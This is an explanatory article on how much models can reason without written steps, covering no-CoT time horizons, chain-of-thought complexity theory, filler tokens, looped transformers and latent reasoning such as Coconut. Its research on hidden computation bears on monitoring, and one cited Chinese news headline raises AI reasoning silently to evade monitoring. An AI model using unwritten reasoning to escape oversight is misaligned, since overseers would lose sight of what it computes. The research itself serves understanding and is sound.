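In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed measuring models' ability to answer immediately by how long the same questions take people. A model's time horizon is the human solving time at which its immediate answers are right half the time. Greenblatt estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, using the model's own estimates of how long people would need.

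Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues extended this to 43 benchmarks and 14 models in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They used measured human times for some questions and estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for others. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval: 167 to 691 days). They acknowledge that some questions test factual recall as well as reasoning.

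In September 2026, the follow-up *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few difficult questions to locate its limit. The estimate from the short-answer benchmarks alone was 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks, and assuming Astra would score zero on each, reduced it to 19 minutes. With the same additions, the horizon for 80% accuracy was a minute and a half.

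The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested mathematical ability separately. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on the institute's findings, says that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.

This doesn't mean that a network performs 40 minutes of human reasoning in one pass. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by how many reasoning tokens an older model, o3-mini, needed, and by that measure GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. o3-mini needed a full pass for each of those tokens. GPT-5.5 almost certainly doesn't repeat all those steps in a single pass. It may work on parts of the problem in parallel, or recognise a method that o3-mini had to find by trial and error.

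Scores on individual tasks are better evidence about search. The table gives the percentage of immediate answers that were correct. The comparison is rough because Astra had a different prompt and one attempt per question instead of eight.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
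| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% | 70% |
| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number-grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed lookup chains of up to ten links without a mistake. It did worst on number grids, where each entry restricts many others and a solver may have to try values and undo them. Its horizon on KenKen was about 15 seconds, compared with roughly 24 minutes on competition mathematics. These results are consistent with the model being able to follow chains and apply familiar methods but not compare many combinations. They don't prove this explanation, because Astra also got only 24% on crosswords, which depend much more on vocabulary.

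### Telling search from judgement

Testing a model on positions that are easy to search but rare in training can help distinguish search from learned judgement. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small language model trained on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each move is one token. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and in 2,996 of 3,000 tests it played exactly the same moves as the program that produced its training data.

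The model then failed on a board that was one move from solved. A search even one move deep would have found the answer, but the model was more than 97% confident in a wrong move. Random boards are almost never that close to the solution, so the model had hardly any examples of such boards to imitate. Its success on scrambled boards therefore came from a learned policy.

Judgement can also succeed where deeper search helps little. In a chess fortress, the weaker side can't win but can keep the opponent out indefinitely, so searching further ahead may turn up only more moves without progress. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network called CF-240M finding the only move that holds such a position and correctly evaluating it as a draw. Recognising the structure is enough to judge the position, without finding a line of play that ends in a draw.

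To show that a network compares several lines, researchers would have to change one that it doesn't choose. They could take a position with two promising moves and alter only the vectors that represent the end of the rejected line, so that they represent a win. If the network switches to that move, its choice depended on a comparison. Repeating this with more alternatives would show how many lines it can compare at once. Cruz's evidence for several sequences is a step towards this, but doesn't show how many lines the network can compare.

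A good test for language models would increase the number of candidates without offering a shortcut. Noisy parity, in which a lamp is on when an odd number of switches in a hidden subset are on, would work well. With 20 switches and a lamp that shows the wrong state 30% of the time, a few hundred observations are enough to identify the right subset among about a million. Gaussian elimination needs 20 correct observations, and picking them at random would take more than a thousand attempts on average. A model that reliably gave the right subset immediately, on freshly generated cases, would almost certainly be comparing many candidates in parallel. If it could follow ten lookups without error but did no better than chance on this test, that would suggest it relies on chain-following and learned judgement rather than parallel search.

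## What written intermediate steps buy

Once a model can write intermediate tokens, its number of layers no longer limits how many dependent steps it can take. A network of fixed size can then run any ordinary program, using about one token for each step the program would take on a simple theoretical computer. Hard search problems still take an enormous number of steps, which requires more tokens but not more parameters.

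### One machine step per token

Theorists measure what written intermediate steps add by comparing language models with Turing machines, which are simple computers that can run any program with at most a polynomial slowdown. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the rules determine which symbol the machine writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head.

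In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine with one token per step. Each token records only what changed in that step, not the whole tape: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. There are finitely many combinations, so a fixed vocabulary can have a token for each.

Suppose the tape head started at cell 0 and the machine has taken three steps. It wrote 1 and moved right, wrote 0 and moved right, then wrote 1 and moved left. The fourth token depends on which symbol is now under the tape head. One attention head adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is at cell 1. Another finds the machine's most recent step at cell 1, which was the second, when it wrote a 0. The feed-forward network then looks up the rule for the current state and a 0, and the model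 outputs the resulting change. The same few layers are enough for every step, however long the computation runs.

Attention computes averages, not sums, so cell 1 appears as 1/3 after three steps but as 1/5 after five. The network therefore pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of steps. The pairs (1/3, 1/3) and (1/5, 1/5) point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network rescales them to the same length. Cell 2 after four steps gives (2/4, 1/4), which points in a different direction. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can do this rescaling. The construction needs a slightly more flexible form of layer normalisation than real models use, and numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

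### How much t tokens can compute

Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) those that some transformer can solve after writing about t intermediate tokens. Both t and the bounds below depend on the input length n. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Merrill and Sabharwal's result is:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The first part follows from the construction above. For the second, a program that simulates the transformer runs n + t passes, one for each token of input and written text. Each pass compares the current position with at most n + t others, so the total number of comparisons is at most (n + t)², which is at most 2(t² + n²).

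Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a bound on memory. A program can simulate the model by storing only the t written tokens and recomputing everything else, so t tokens provide about t symbols of working memory, which is very little when t is small.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer of fixed size can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most what a program with about log n bits of memory can solve |
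| About n | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A model with a fixed number of layers seems unable to follow five objects through a series of rearrangements without writing intermediate steps, but it can do so using one token per move. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so the model can write the current order after each move and work out the next one from it. Written steps also let the model decide whether a set of rules with several premises is consistent, because it can apply one rule at a time.

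Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can solve systems of linear equations by writing out the steps, according to *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024). Elimination solves the hidden-parity problem with a hundred switches in about a million steps, so a model could identify the right subset among 10^30 using a number of tokens that would nearly fit in a large context. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that polynomially many tokens are enough to solve every problem in P/poly if the vectors that encode token positions can differ for each input length, because those vectors then act as the advice string.

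### Why more tokens always solve more problems

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that a large enough increase in the token budget always makes more problems solvable. For every reasonable token budget r of at least n, and every ε above 0, CoT(r) is strictly smaller than CoT(r^(1+ε)). For example, some problem can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with any constant multiple of n.

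A weaker version follows from the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which states that Turing machines can solve more problems when they get slightly more time. In about r² steps, a Turing machine can simulate a model that writes r tokens, so some problem that a Turing machine can solve in r^2.1 steps can't be solved by a model with r tokens. A model can solve it with r^2.1 tokens by writing one token for each step. This doesn't settle whether a model can solve more problems with r^1.1 tokens than with r.

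Padding the inputs closes the gap. Suppose that a model could solve with n tokens every problem it can solve with n^1.1, where n is the input length. For any problem it can solve with n^1.2 tokens, we can add blank symbols to every input until its length is N = n^(1.2/1.1), which is about n^1.09. The answers stay the same, and n^1.2 equals N^1.1, so by the supposition about N tokens are enough.

A model that receives the original input can write the blanks itself and continue as if they had been part of the input. It writes a total number of tokens proportional to N, which grows more slowly than n^1.1. So any problem that can be solved with n^1.2 tokens can also be solved with n^1.1. Repeating the argument extends this to n^1.3, n^1.4 and eventually n^2.1, which contradicts the weaker version. The budget has to be at least n because writing the blanks uses tokens.

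The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it guarantees only that such problems exist. It doesn't establish how many tokens SAT takes.

### The price of a hard search

The earlier impossibility argument implies that no fixed model can solve SAT at every input length with polynomially many tokens unless P equals NP. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that the same limit applies to every NP-hard problem.

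The number of tokens doesn't have to be exponential, because a model could in principle write out the steps of the algorithms that refuted ETH. But for any problem small enough to fit in a computer, older search methods need far fewer tokens.

Writing out intermediate steps shifts the growth from the size of the network to the length of the written search. The network that tests all assignments in one pass needs 34 million hidden units for 25 variables, while a model that writes its search down can be much smaller. Pan and colleagues construct a transformer with seven layers, five attention heads and a number of parameters that grows only with the square of the number of variables, and prove that it solves every 3-SAT formula up to a chosen size.

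### A search in nineteen tokens

Their transformer uses the backtracking method DPLL. It writes down each guess and each consequence, and when a clause becomes false it writes a backtracking mark and starts a new attempt with the last guess reversed. One of their examples has four variables and six clauses:

1. not A1 or not A2 or not A4
2. not A1 or A3 or A4
3. not A1 or not A2 or not A3
4. A1 or not A2 or not A4
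5. A1 or A2 or not A4
6. A1 or not A2 or A4

A guess takes two tokens, one to mark it as a guess and one for the value. Everything else takes one. (The table corrects two slips in the trace as Pan and colleagues print it.)

| The model writes | Tokens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guess that A2 is true | 2 | No clause forces a value yet |
| Guess that A1 is true | 2 | Still no clause forces a value |
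| A4 is false | 1 | Clause 1 would otherwise be false |
| A3 is true | 1 | Clause 2 would otherwise be false |
| Backtrack | 1 | Clause 3 is false |
| Guess that A2 is true | 2 | This guess still stands, so the model copies it |
| A1 is false | 1 | This reverses the last guess |
| A4 is false | 1 | Clause 4 would otherwise be false |
| Backtrack | 1 | Clause 6 is false |
| A2 is false | 1 | This reverses the only guess left |
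| Guess that A3 is true | 2 | No clause forces a value |
| Guess that A4 is true | 2 | No clause forces a value |
| A1 is true | 1 | Clause 5 would otherwise be false |
| Satisfiable | 1 | Every clause is true |

Two contradictions ruled out all eight assignments in which A2 is true. Copying the guesses that are still in effect uses extra tokens, but it lets the network find the current assignment by reading only what follows the last backtracking mark.

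The network checks all the clauses at once. With p variables there are 2p literals, and each clause becomes a vector with a 1 for every literal it contains. The current assignment becomes a similar vector with a 1 for every true literal. The dot product of the two vectors is the number of true literals in the clause. An attention head negates this number, so the clause with the fewest true literals scores highest, and compares the clauses with a dummy position whose score is always −0.5. If some clause has no true literals, its score of 0 is the highest. If every clause has at least one, their scores are all −1 or lower, so the dummy position has the highest score and the model writes "satisfiable".

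Two more heads count the literals in each clause that aren't false yet. A count of zero means a contradiction, and a count of one means the remaining literal must be true. Because the heads process all clauses in parallel, the bound on the number of tokens doesn't depend on the number of clauses. A Turing machine would have to read the clauses one by one, so this method needs far fewer tokens than a step-by-step simulation of a Turing machine.

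Softmax never puts all the attention on the highest score, and the resulting error grows with the size of the formula, so one set of network weights works only up to a maximum number of variables. Pan and colleagues built the network for up to 20 variables, without any training, and ran it on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas near the phase transition. It answered every one correctly.

### What a million tokens buys

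By the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, a million tokens lets the network handle 20 more variables if it uses nearly all its arithmetic to test assignments. A model that writes down each attempt uses its tokens less efficiently. Pan and colleagues' worst-case bound for p variables is p × 2^(p+1) tokens, which is about the number needed to write out every branch. At that rate, a million tokens covers 15 variables in total.

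Backtracking usually takes far fewer tokens than the worst-case bound. In the tests on up to 20 variables, the model never wrote more than 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, which is about 485 for 20 variables, while the worst-case bound is 42 million. The last column below assumes that the same bound holds for larger random formulas, which nobody has tested with this network.

| Tokens | Variables, writing out every branch | Variables, backtracking as in the tests |
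|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 27 |
| 1 million | 15 | 124 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 237 |

Both columns grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Writing a thousand times as many tokens adds nine variables in one column and about a hundred in the other. A better search method therefore helps more than any realistic increase in text length, but the number of tokens needed still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

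### Tasks that need at least n tokens

For some easier problems, researchers have proved, without assuming anything about P and NP, how many tokens a model has to write. One is parity, which asks whether a row of n bits contains an odd number of ones. A model can write the running answer after each bit, which takes n tokens. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every method needs at least a constant fraction of n tokens if each attention head reads only the one position with the highest score.

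The position a head reads can depend on the entire input, so the proof needs more than a count of heads. To find out whether a row contains a 0, for example, a single head can attend directly to one. Amiri and colleagues show that a small share of the bits can be set so that the heads attend to those bits. If the written text is short, fixing a few more bits then determines every token the model writes, including the answer. Many bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model gets some inputs wrong.

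Tomlinson and colleagues use a different restriction. They cut the text at an arbitrary point and assume that only a fixed amount of information can cross from left to right. This information consists of a summary of a few bits and a few tokens that the model can look up from the left side. If the summary has *a* bits, then among more than 2^*a* different left sides, at least two have the same summary. If the looked-up tokens are also the same, the model writes the same text in both cases, even when the correct answers differ.

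The table leaves out constant factors. Its first four rows use the assumption of Amiri and colleagues, and the last three use that of Tomlinson and colleagues.

| Task | Tokens needed | Best method found |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n |
| Product of two n-digit numbers | n | n log n |
| Median of n numbers | n | n |
| Finding whether a path exists, E links and V nodes | E log V | E log V |
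| Deciding whether most of n bits are ones | n | n log n |
| Finding two numbers in a list of n that combine with the last to give zero | n | n |
| Finding whether a path exists, m links and n nodes | m | n² |

These bounds depend heavily on the assumptions. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, parity takes no intermediate tokens, because one bit can summarise everything to the left of the cut. Fixed-depth transformers with softmax can also express parity in a single pass, though they have trouble learning it for long inputs. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, small transformers learned parity on up to 500 bits if they wrote at least about every third running answer, but not if they skipped more. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used reasoning tokens roughly in proportion to input length on their three tasks, and that tight limits on reasoning made its answers much worse.

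All of these problems are in P, and their token bounds are small compared with the number of tokens a hard search probably takes. Nobody has proved a lower bound for SAT much above n tokens. A lower bound on Turing machine time would imply one on tokens, but Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the conversion loses a factor of n², because a single pass can already take n² time. Almost no proven time bounds for specific problems are large enough to be useful after this loss.

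### Erasing finished work

An ordinary model can only add to the text that serves as its memory. A backtracking search over p variables needs to remember only the current branch, which has at most p values, but the model's context also keeps every branch it has abandoned. A model can therefore run out of context on a search that it has enough time to finish.

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets the model mark finished work for deletion. The model writes one marker before it starts on a subproblem, a second when it has the answer, and a third after stating the answer. Software then deletes the markers and all the work between the first two, leaving only the subproblem's answer in the context. Subproblems can be nested. In the trace above, everything up to the second contradiction could be reduced to the statement that A2 is false.

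For 3-SAT formulas with ten variables, erasing reduced the longest text the model had to hold from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. For quantified formulas, which express claims such as "some value of A1 works for every value of A2," the reduction was larger, from 151,661 tokens to 649.

Yang and colleagues also trained transformers with 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens on zebra puzzles with five houses and five attributes, which have about 25 billion candidate grids. The model had to name the owner of the fish. With erasing, it was right on 97% of 100 new puzzles. An identical network that had to keep all its work was right on 25%, barely better than guessing among the five houses. Without erasing, the text for one puzzle could reach 151,192 tokens, far more than the context could hold. Erasing cut the maximum to 3,335, which is still over the limit but much closer to it.

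Erasing intermediate text reduces the memory a model needs but not the number of steps. Yang and colleagues prove that if a Turing machine takes T steps and uses S cells of tape, their method can do the same computation with a number of tokens proportional to T and a context proportional to S. The model erases only when the text is twice as long as what it needs to keep, because erasing after every token would mean rewriting the S symbols it still needs each time, which would multiply the work by S. With a context of polynomial length, such a model can solve SAT at every size and even quantified formulas, which are probably harder, but it may have to write for an exponentially long time. Erasing also reduces the computation per token, since attention has less text to cover.

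A short context doesn't limit what a model can compute if something else stores the rest of the text. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) describes a system in which a model reads a small window at the front of a long text and adds its output to the end. The window then moves forward, so the text works like a queue, and symbols that the model copies to the end unchanged reach the window again later. With 2,027 fixed rules for what to add, this system can simulate any Turing machine. Given a suitable prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all of the rules correctly.

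### Guessing and checking

A model can make many short attempts instead of one long search, and a program can keep any answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. About 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

The amount of search needed depends almost entirely on how good the guesses are. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and a single solution, and the model guesses each variable correctly with the same probability, independently of the rest.

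| Chance of getting each variable right | Chance of getting all 100 right | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 × 10^−31 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 60% | 7 × 10^−23 | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| 80% | 2 × 10^−10 | 4.9 billion |
| 90% | 0.003% | 38,000 |
| 99% | 37% | 2.7 |

Blind guessing on a formula with n variables takes 2^n attempts, while a model that has learned to guess well on this kind of formula might need only a few. But unless its guesses get more accurate as formulas grow, the number of attempts still grows exponentially. At 90% accuracy per variable, every 22 extra variables multiply the number of attempts by about ten.

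Repairing a wrong guess is better than starting again. Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm for 3-SAT starts with a random assignment of the n variables. It then repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its three variables at random. At least one of the three has a different value in any solution, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of bringing the assignment closer to that solution. If the algorithm hasn't found a solution after 3n flips, it starts over with a new random assignment. It needs about (4/3)^n attempts, which for 100 variables is roughly 3 trillion, compared with about 10^30 possible assignments.

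Real attempts aren't independent, since they come from the same network. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts across a set of questions. If its chance is 10% on every question, ten attempts at each will solve about 65% of them. But if it always solves a tenth of the questions and a systematic error makes it always fail the rest, it will still solve only 10%, however many attempts it gets.

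Sampling doesn't get around the limits on polynomial-time computation either, because a program could run all the attempts and checks itself. Under the usual assumptions, an attempt's chance of success on the hardest formulas must therefore shrink faster than 1 over any polynomial. The practical advantage over a single long text is that many computers can make attempts at the same time, but an attempt can't use contradictions that the others found.

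### Verifiers and tree search

For SAT, a verifier that checks proposed solutions is never wrong, but it can only confirm that a formula has a solution. If a thousand assignments fail, the formula may still have one, whereas a backtracking search that finishes without finding a solution proves that there is none.

Many questions have no exact check, so developers train a second model, called a verifier, to judge the answers. Its errors matter more as correct answers get rarer. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. For each right answer, it also accepts about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of accepted answers are right. To be useful, the verifier has to accept wrong answers less often than the model produces right ones.

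A verifier that can judge unfinished answers saves much more. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 choices between two options, and only one sequence is correct. Guessing whole sequences takes about a million attempts on average. If a wrong choice causes a visible contradiction straight away, a solver needs to try at most 40 options. If the contradiction appears only ten choices later, each wrong turn can lead to about 2,000 options, and the total can reach about 41,000. This kind of tree search takes longer when the solver has to follow wrong branches further before it can reject them, which is why 3-SAT formulas near the phase transition are so hard.

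The backtracking trace is already a tree search, which the model carries out entirely in its own text. In a chess program such as Leela, ordinary software keeps track of the tree, and the network only suggests moves and evaluates positions. Software can also manage the tree for a language model by asking it for several possible next steps and continuing from those that a verifier rates highest. This avoids copying errors and keeps abandoned branches out of the context.

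Unlike a contradiction in a formula, an evaluation of an unfinished answer is usually fallible. If a verifier wrongly rejects the correct option 5% of the time at each of 20 choices, the correct sequence survives only 36% of the time. A program that uses such a verifier has to keep several branches open or return to ones it has rejected, which adds back some of the search the verifier eliminated.

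## Extra computation that is not written out

A model can do more computation before it answers without writing down any steps. It can process filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer. It can also run the same layers several times, which is called looping, or feed an internal vector back in as its next input instead of a token. Filler tokens let the network do more work in parallel, while looping and fed-back vectors also let it take more steps in sequence. All three methods help with some search problems, but under the usual assumptions none solves SAT with a polynomial amount of computation.

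### Searching with dots

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested filler tokens on a version of 3SUM. Each item is a short row of digits, and the model must decide whether any three items sum to 0 modulo 10 in every position. Among 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because their first digits (1 + 7 + 2) and their second digits (0 + 3 + 7) both sum to 10.

Twelve items can form 220 triples. A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing on this data. With dots between the question and the answer, the same kind of network was right every time, after one-fifth as many passes over the training data.

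The dots look identical, but each has its own position, so the model can use them to search all 66 pairs of items in parallel, one pair per dot. In one layer, it can add up the pair at each dot's position. In the next, it can check whether some third item brings each sum to zero. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether any dot has a match.

To check that the network used the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% at 60% of the original number. The researchers had supplied n² dots for n items, which form about n²/2 pairs, so the method should need about half the dots.

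The network learned this method from training examples, half of which had the pair sums written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on dots, accuracy on 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. Worked solutions in which each step depended on the last one didn't help either, because the computation at one dot can't use the result of an earlier dot's full pass.

For the same reason, filler doesn't remove the limit on dependent steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even with polynomially many filler tokens. With n² dots, for example, its input has n + n² tokens. A circuit whose size is polynomial in n + n² also has size polynomial in n, and the number of levels in the circuit stays the same.

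Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove the converse, that fixed-depth transformers with enough filler (padding) can solve every problem in TC0. In their construction, each padding token stands for one combination of k positions in the input, so n^k tokens cover all the combinations. For 3SUM, each of n³ tokens could check one triple. An attention head would then average the results, and an average above zero would mean that at least one triple passed the check. The construction needs numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. With constant precision, according to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), padded transformers can solve only the problems in AC0, a smaller class.

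The exponent k has to stay fixed as inputs get longer. Giving each assignment of n true-or-false variables its own padding token would take 2^n tokens. Kimi K3's context of 2^20 tokens could hold the padding for at most 19 variables, which would fill half the context and leave the other half for the formula.

### Filler in large language models

Filler tokens did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, but they often help newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) put the numbers from 1 to 300 between a problem and its answer, and Claude Opus 4.5's score on 907 fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51%. Dots and placeholder Latin text worked about as well, and so did showing the problem five times.

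The effect of filler varies between models. On generated arithmetic problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59% but made no clear difference to GPT-4.1's. Gemini 3 Pro scored 53% without filler, 32% with it, and 68% when the prompt contained each problem ten times.

Filler might help only by changing how a model interprets the prompt. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested what happens at the filler positions in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, in *Reading Between the Dots*. In one task, the models had to compute 3da − 79 from equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

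The researchers then took pairs of questions that differed in an intermediate value and copied DeepSeek's stored vectors for the filler positions from one question into the other. The answer changed in 35% of 409 pairs. In 6%, the model gave the answer to the question the vectors came from. The filler positions therefore hold information about the particular question, which a change in interpretation alone wouldn't explain.

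In the example, the calculation runs through 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. When DeepSeek V3 answers immediately, values like these appear in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appear in the same layer order but across many positions. When it writes out its steps, each value appears just before the model writes it. So on this task, filler gives the model more positions to use in its usual single pass but doesn't turn that pass into a longer chain of steps.

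Filler tokens help little with exhaustive search. Three hundred of them multiply the computation by about 300, which would cover only eight more variables even if the network used all of it to test assignments.

### Running the same layers again

Looping makes a network deeper without adding parameters. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. Huginn runs the middle four layers repeatedly, so 30 loops make it 124 layers deep. Each loop takes as much arithmetic as running four new layers would.

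The number of loops can also grow with the input length n. If it grows with log n, the doubling method from earlier can follow paths through graphs of any size. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with polynomially many padding tokens and on the order of (log n)^d loops can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. This class is defined like TC0, except that the number of levels in the circuit grows with (log n)^d.

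| Number of loops | Problems it can solve | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | TC0 | Sorting, multiplication, 3SUM |
| About log n | TC^1 | Finding a path in a graph, evaluating a formula with given values |
| About (log n)^d | TC^d | Circuits with about (log n)^d levels |
| Any fixed power of log n | NC | Everything that parallel circuits of this kind can compute |

According to *Looped Transformers* (2026), padding expands the workspace and recurrence increases sequential depth. Neither can replace the other, since a network with a constant number of loops stays within TC0 even with any polynomial amount of padding.

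Everything in NC is also in P, so none of these models can solve SAT at every input length unless P equals NP. They probably can't handle every set of rules with several premises either. A polynomial number of loops would help with those rules, but solving SAT at every input length would still require P to equal NP.

### Small networks for Sudoku and mazes

Some striking results with loops come from tiny networks that solve puzzles and don't write text. In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published the simpler Tiny Recursive Model later that year. Both models learned from about 1,000 original puzzles per task. The table gives the share of new puzzles each model solved completely.

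| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55% | 75% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | At most 7 million | 87% | 85% |

*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) notes that recurrent models with 7 million parameters have also beaten language models with more than 10 billion on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

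These networks encode the whole grid in a set of vectors and update all of them in every loop, rather than filling in one cell at a time, so they can revise any cell later. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has two parts, one of which updates more often than the other. The Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network, which updates its working vectors several times, uses them to revise its current answer, and repeats the cycle.

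A Sudoku with 55 blank cells has 9^55, or about 3 × 10^52, possible fillings. No network could test them all, so the networks must rule out most fillings without testing them individually, as a human solver does. But the Sudoku grids are all 9 × 9, and each network is trained for one type of puzzle, so the networks' scores don't indicate how many loops larger grids would take.

### Feeding a vector back in

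When a language model writes a token, only that token goes back into the first layer. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. The final vector used to choose it can hold far more. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, this vector has 768 entries, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits per entry.

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the network's final-layer vector back in as input instead of turning it into a written token. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes how it works. A special token starts the latent reasoning. From that token on, the final-layer vector at each position becomes the input at the next position. These vectors are called continuous thoughts. After a fixed number of them, often six, another special token switches the model back to text. Because each thought enters at the first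 layer, the chain of dependent steps can grow as it does with written tokens.

The model first learns to solve problems with written steps. Training then replaces one step at a time with a continuous thought until no written steps are left. A related method, CODI, trains one network both with and without written steps and makes its internal vectors just before the answer match in the two cases.

### How one vector can hold a whole frontier

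A written token normally commits the model to one step, such as going from A to B. A continuous thought could in principle represent several possible steps at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues made this precise in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), using the problem of finding which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a starting node.

Suppose the links are A to B, A to C, B to D, C to D and E to F, and the question is whether D or F can be reached from A. Each node gets its own entry in the vector. The search starts with only A marked:

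(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

In the first layer, the position for each link collects the link's two ends. In the second, the current thought acts as a query and the start of each link as a key. The dot product is positive for exactly those links that start at a marked node, here A to B and A to C. Attention reads the far ends of both links at once and adds them to the vector:

(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)

In the next step, the links from B and C both lead to D. D therefore gets more weight than a node with one incoming link, and a feed-forward network evens out the weights and removes small errors. (The real construction also rescales the vector to a fixed length, which is left out here.) The result is:

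(1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)

Finally, the model compares the vector with the two candidates. D's entry is positive and F's is zero, so the answer is D.

Two layers are enough, and the number of thoughts only has to match the greatest distance between connected nodes. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its tokens needs about n² tokens for n nodes. The frontier, the set of nodes the search has just reached, never has more than n nodes, so a vector with n entries can always hold it.

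### Why assignments don't fit in the same way

The construction saves a lot of work because routes that meet can merge. In the earlier row of 31 towns, the two roads between neighbours create about a billion routes. To find which towns are reachable, a search only has to record the 31 towns, because how it reached a town doesn't affect where it can go next.

Partial assignments of a formula usually can't merge like this, since any earlier choice may matter in a later clause. Recording an arbitrary set of assignments takes one bit for each possible assignment, or 2^n bits for n variables. Each internal vector in Kimi K2 has about 7,000 entries, or about 112,000 bits at 16 bits per entry. That is enough to record any set of assignments to 16 variables, but not to 17.

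A shorter code loses information. Suppose each assignment becomes a vector with +1 for a true variable and −1 for a false one. The assignments 10 and 01 become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which add up to (0, 0). The vectors for 11 and 00 also add up to (0, 0), but 10 and 01 both satisfy the formula (A1 or A2) and (not A1 or not A2), while neither 11 nor 00 does.

Some huge sets have short descriptions, such as "all assignments in which A1 is true". A formula is also a short description of the set of its solutions, but it can be hard to find out whether that set is empty. Unless P equals NP, no encoding can remove this difficulty in general, because polynomially many thoughts still add up to a polynomial-time computation.

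### What Coconut's thoughts do

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hao and colleagues looked for signs of parallel search in Coconut on ProsQA, a task that gives statements such as "every A is a B" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Answering requires finding a path from one category to another. After each thought, they made the model switch to text and measured how likely it was to name each category. Several categories had substantial probability at first, and later the probability concentrated on those that led to the answer.

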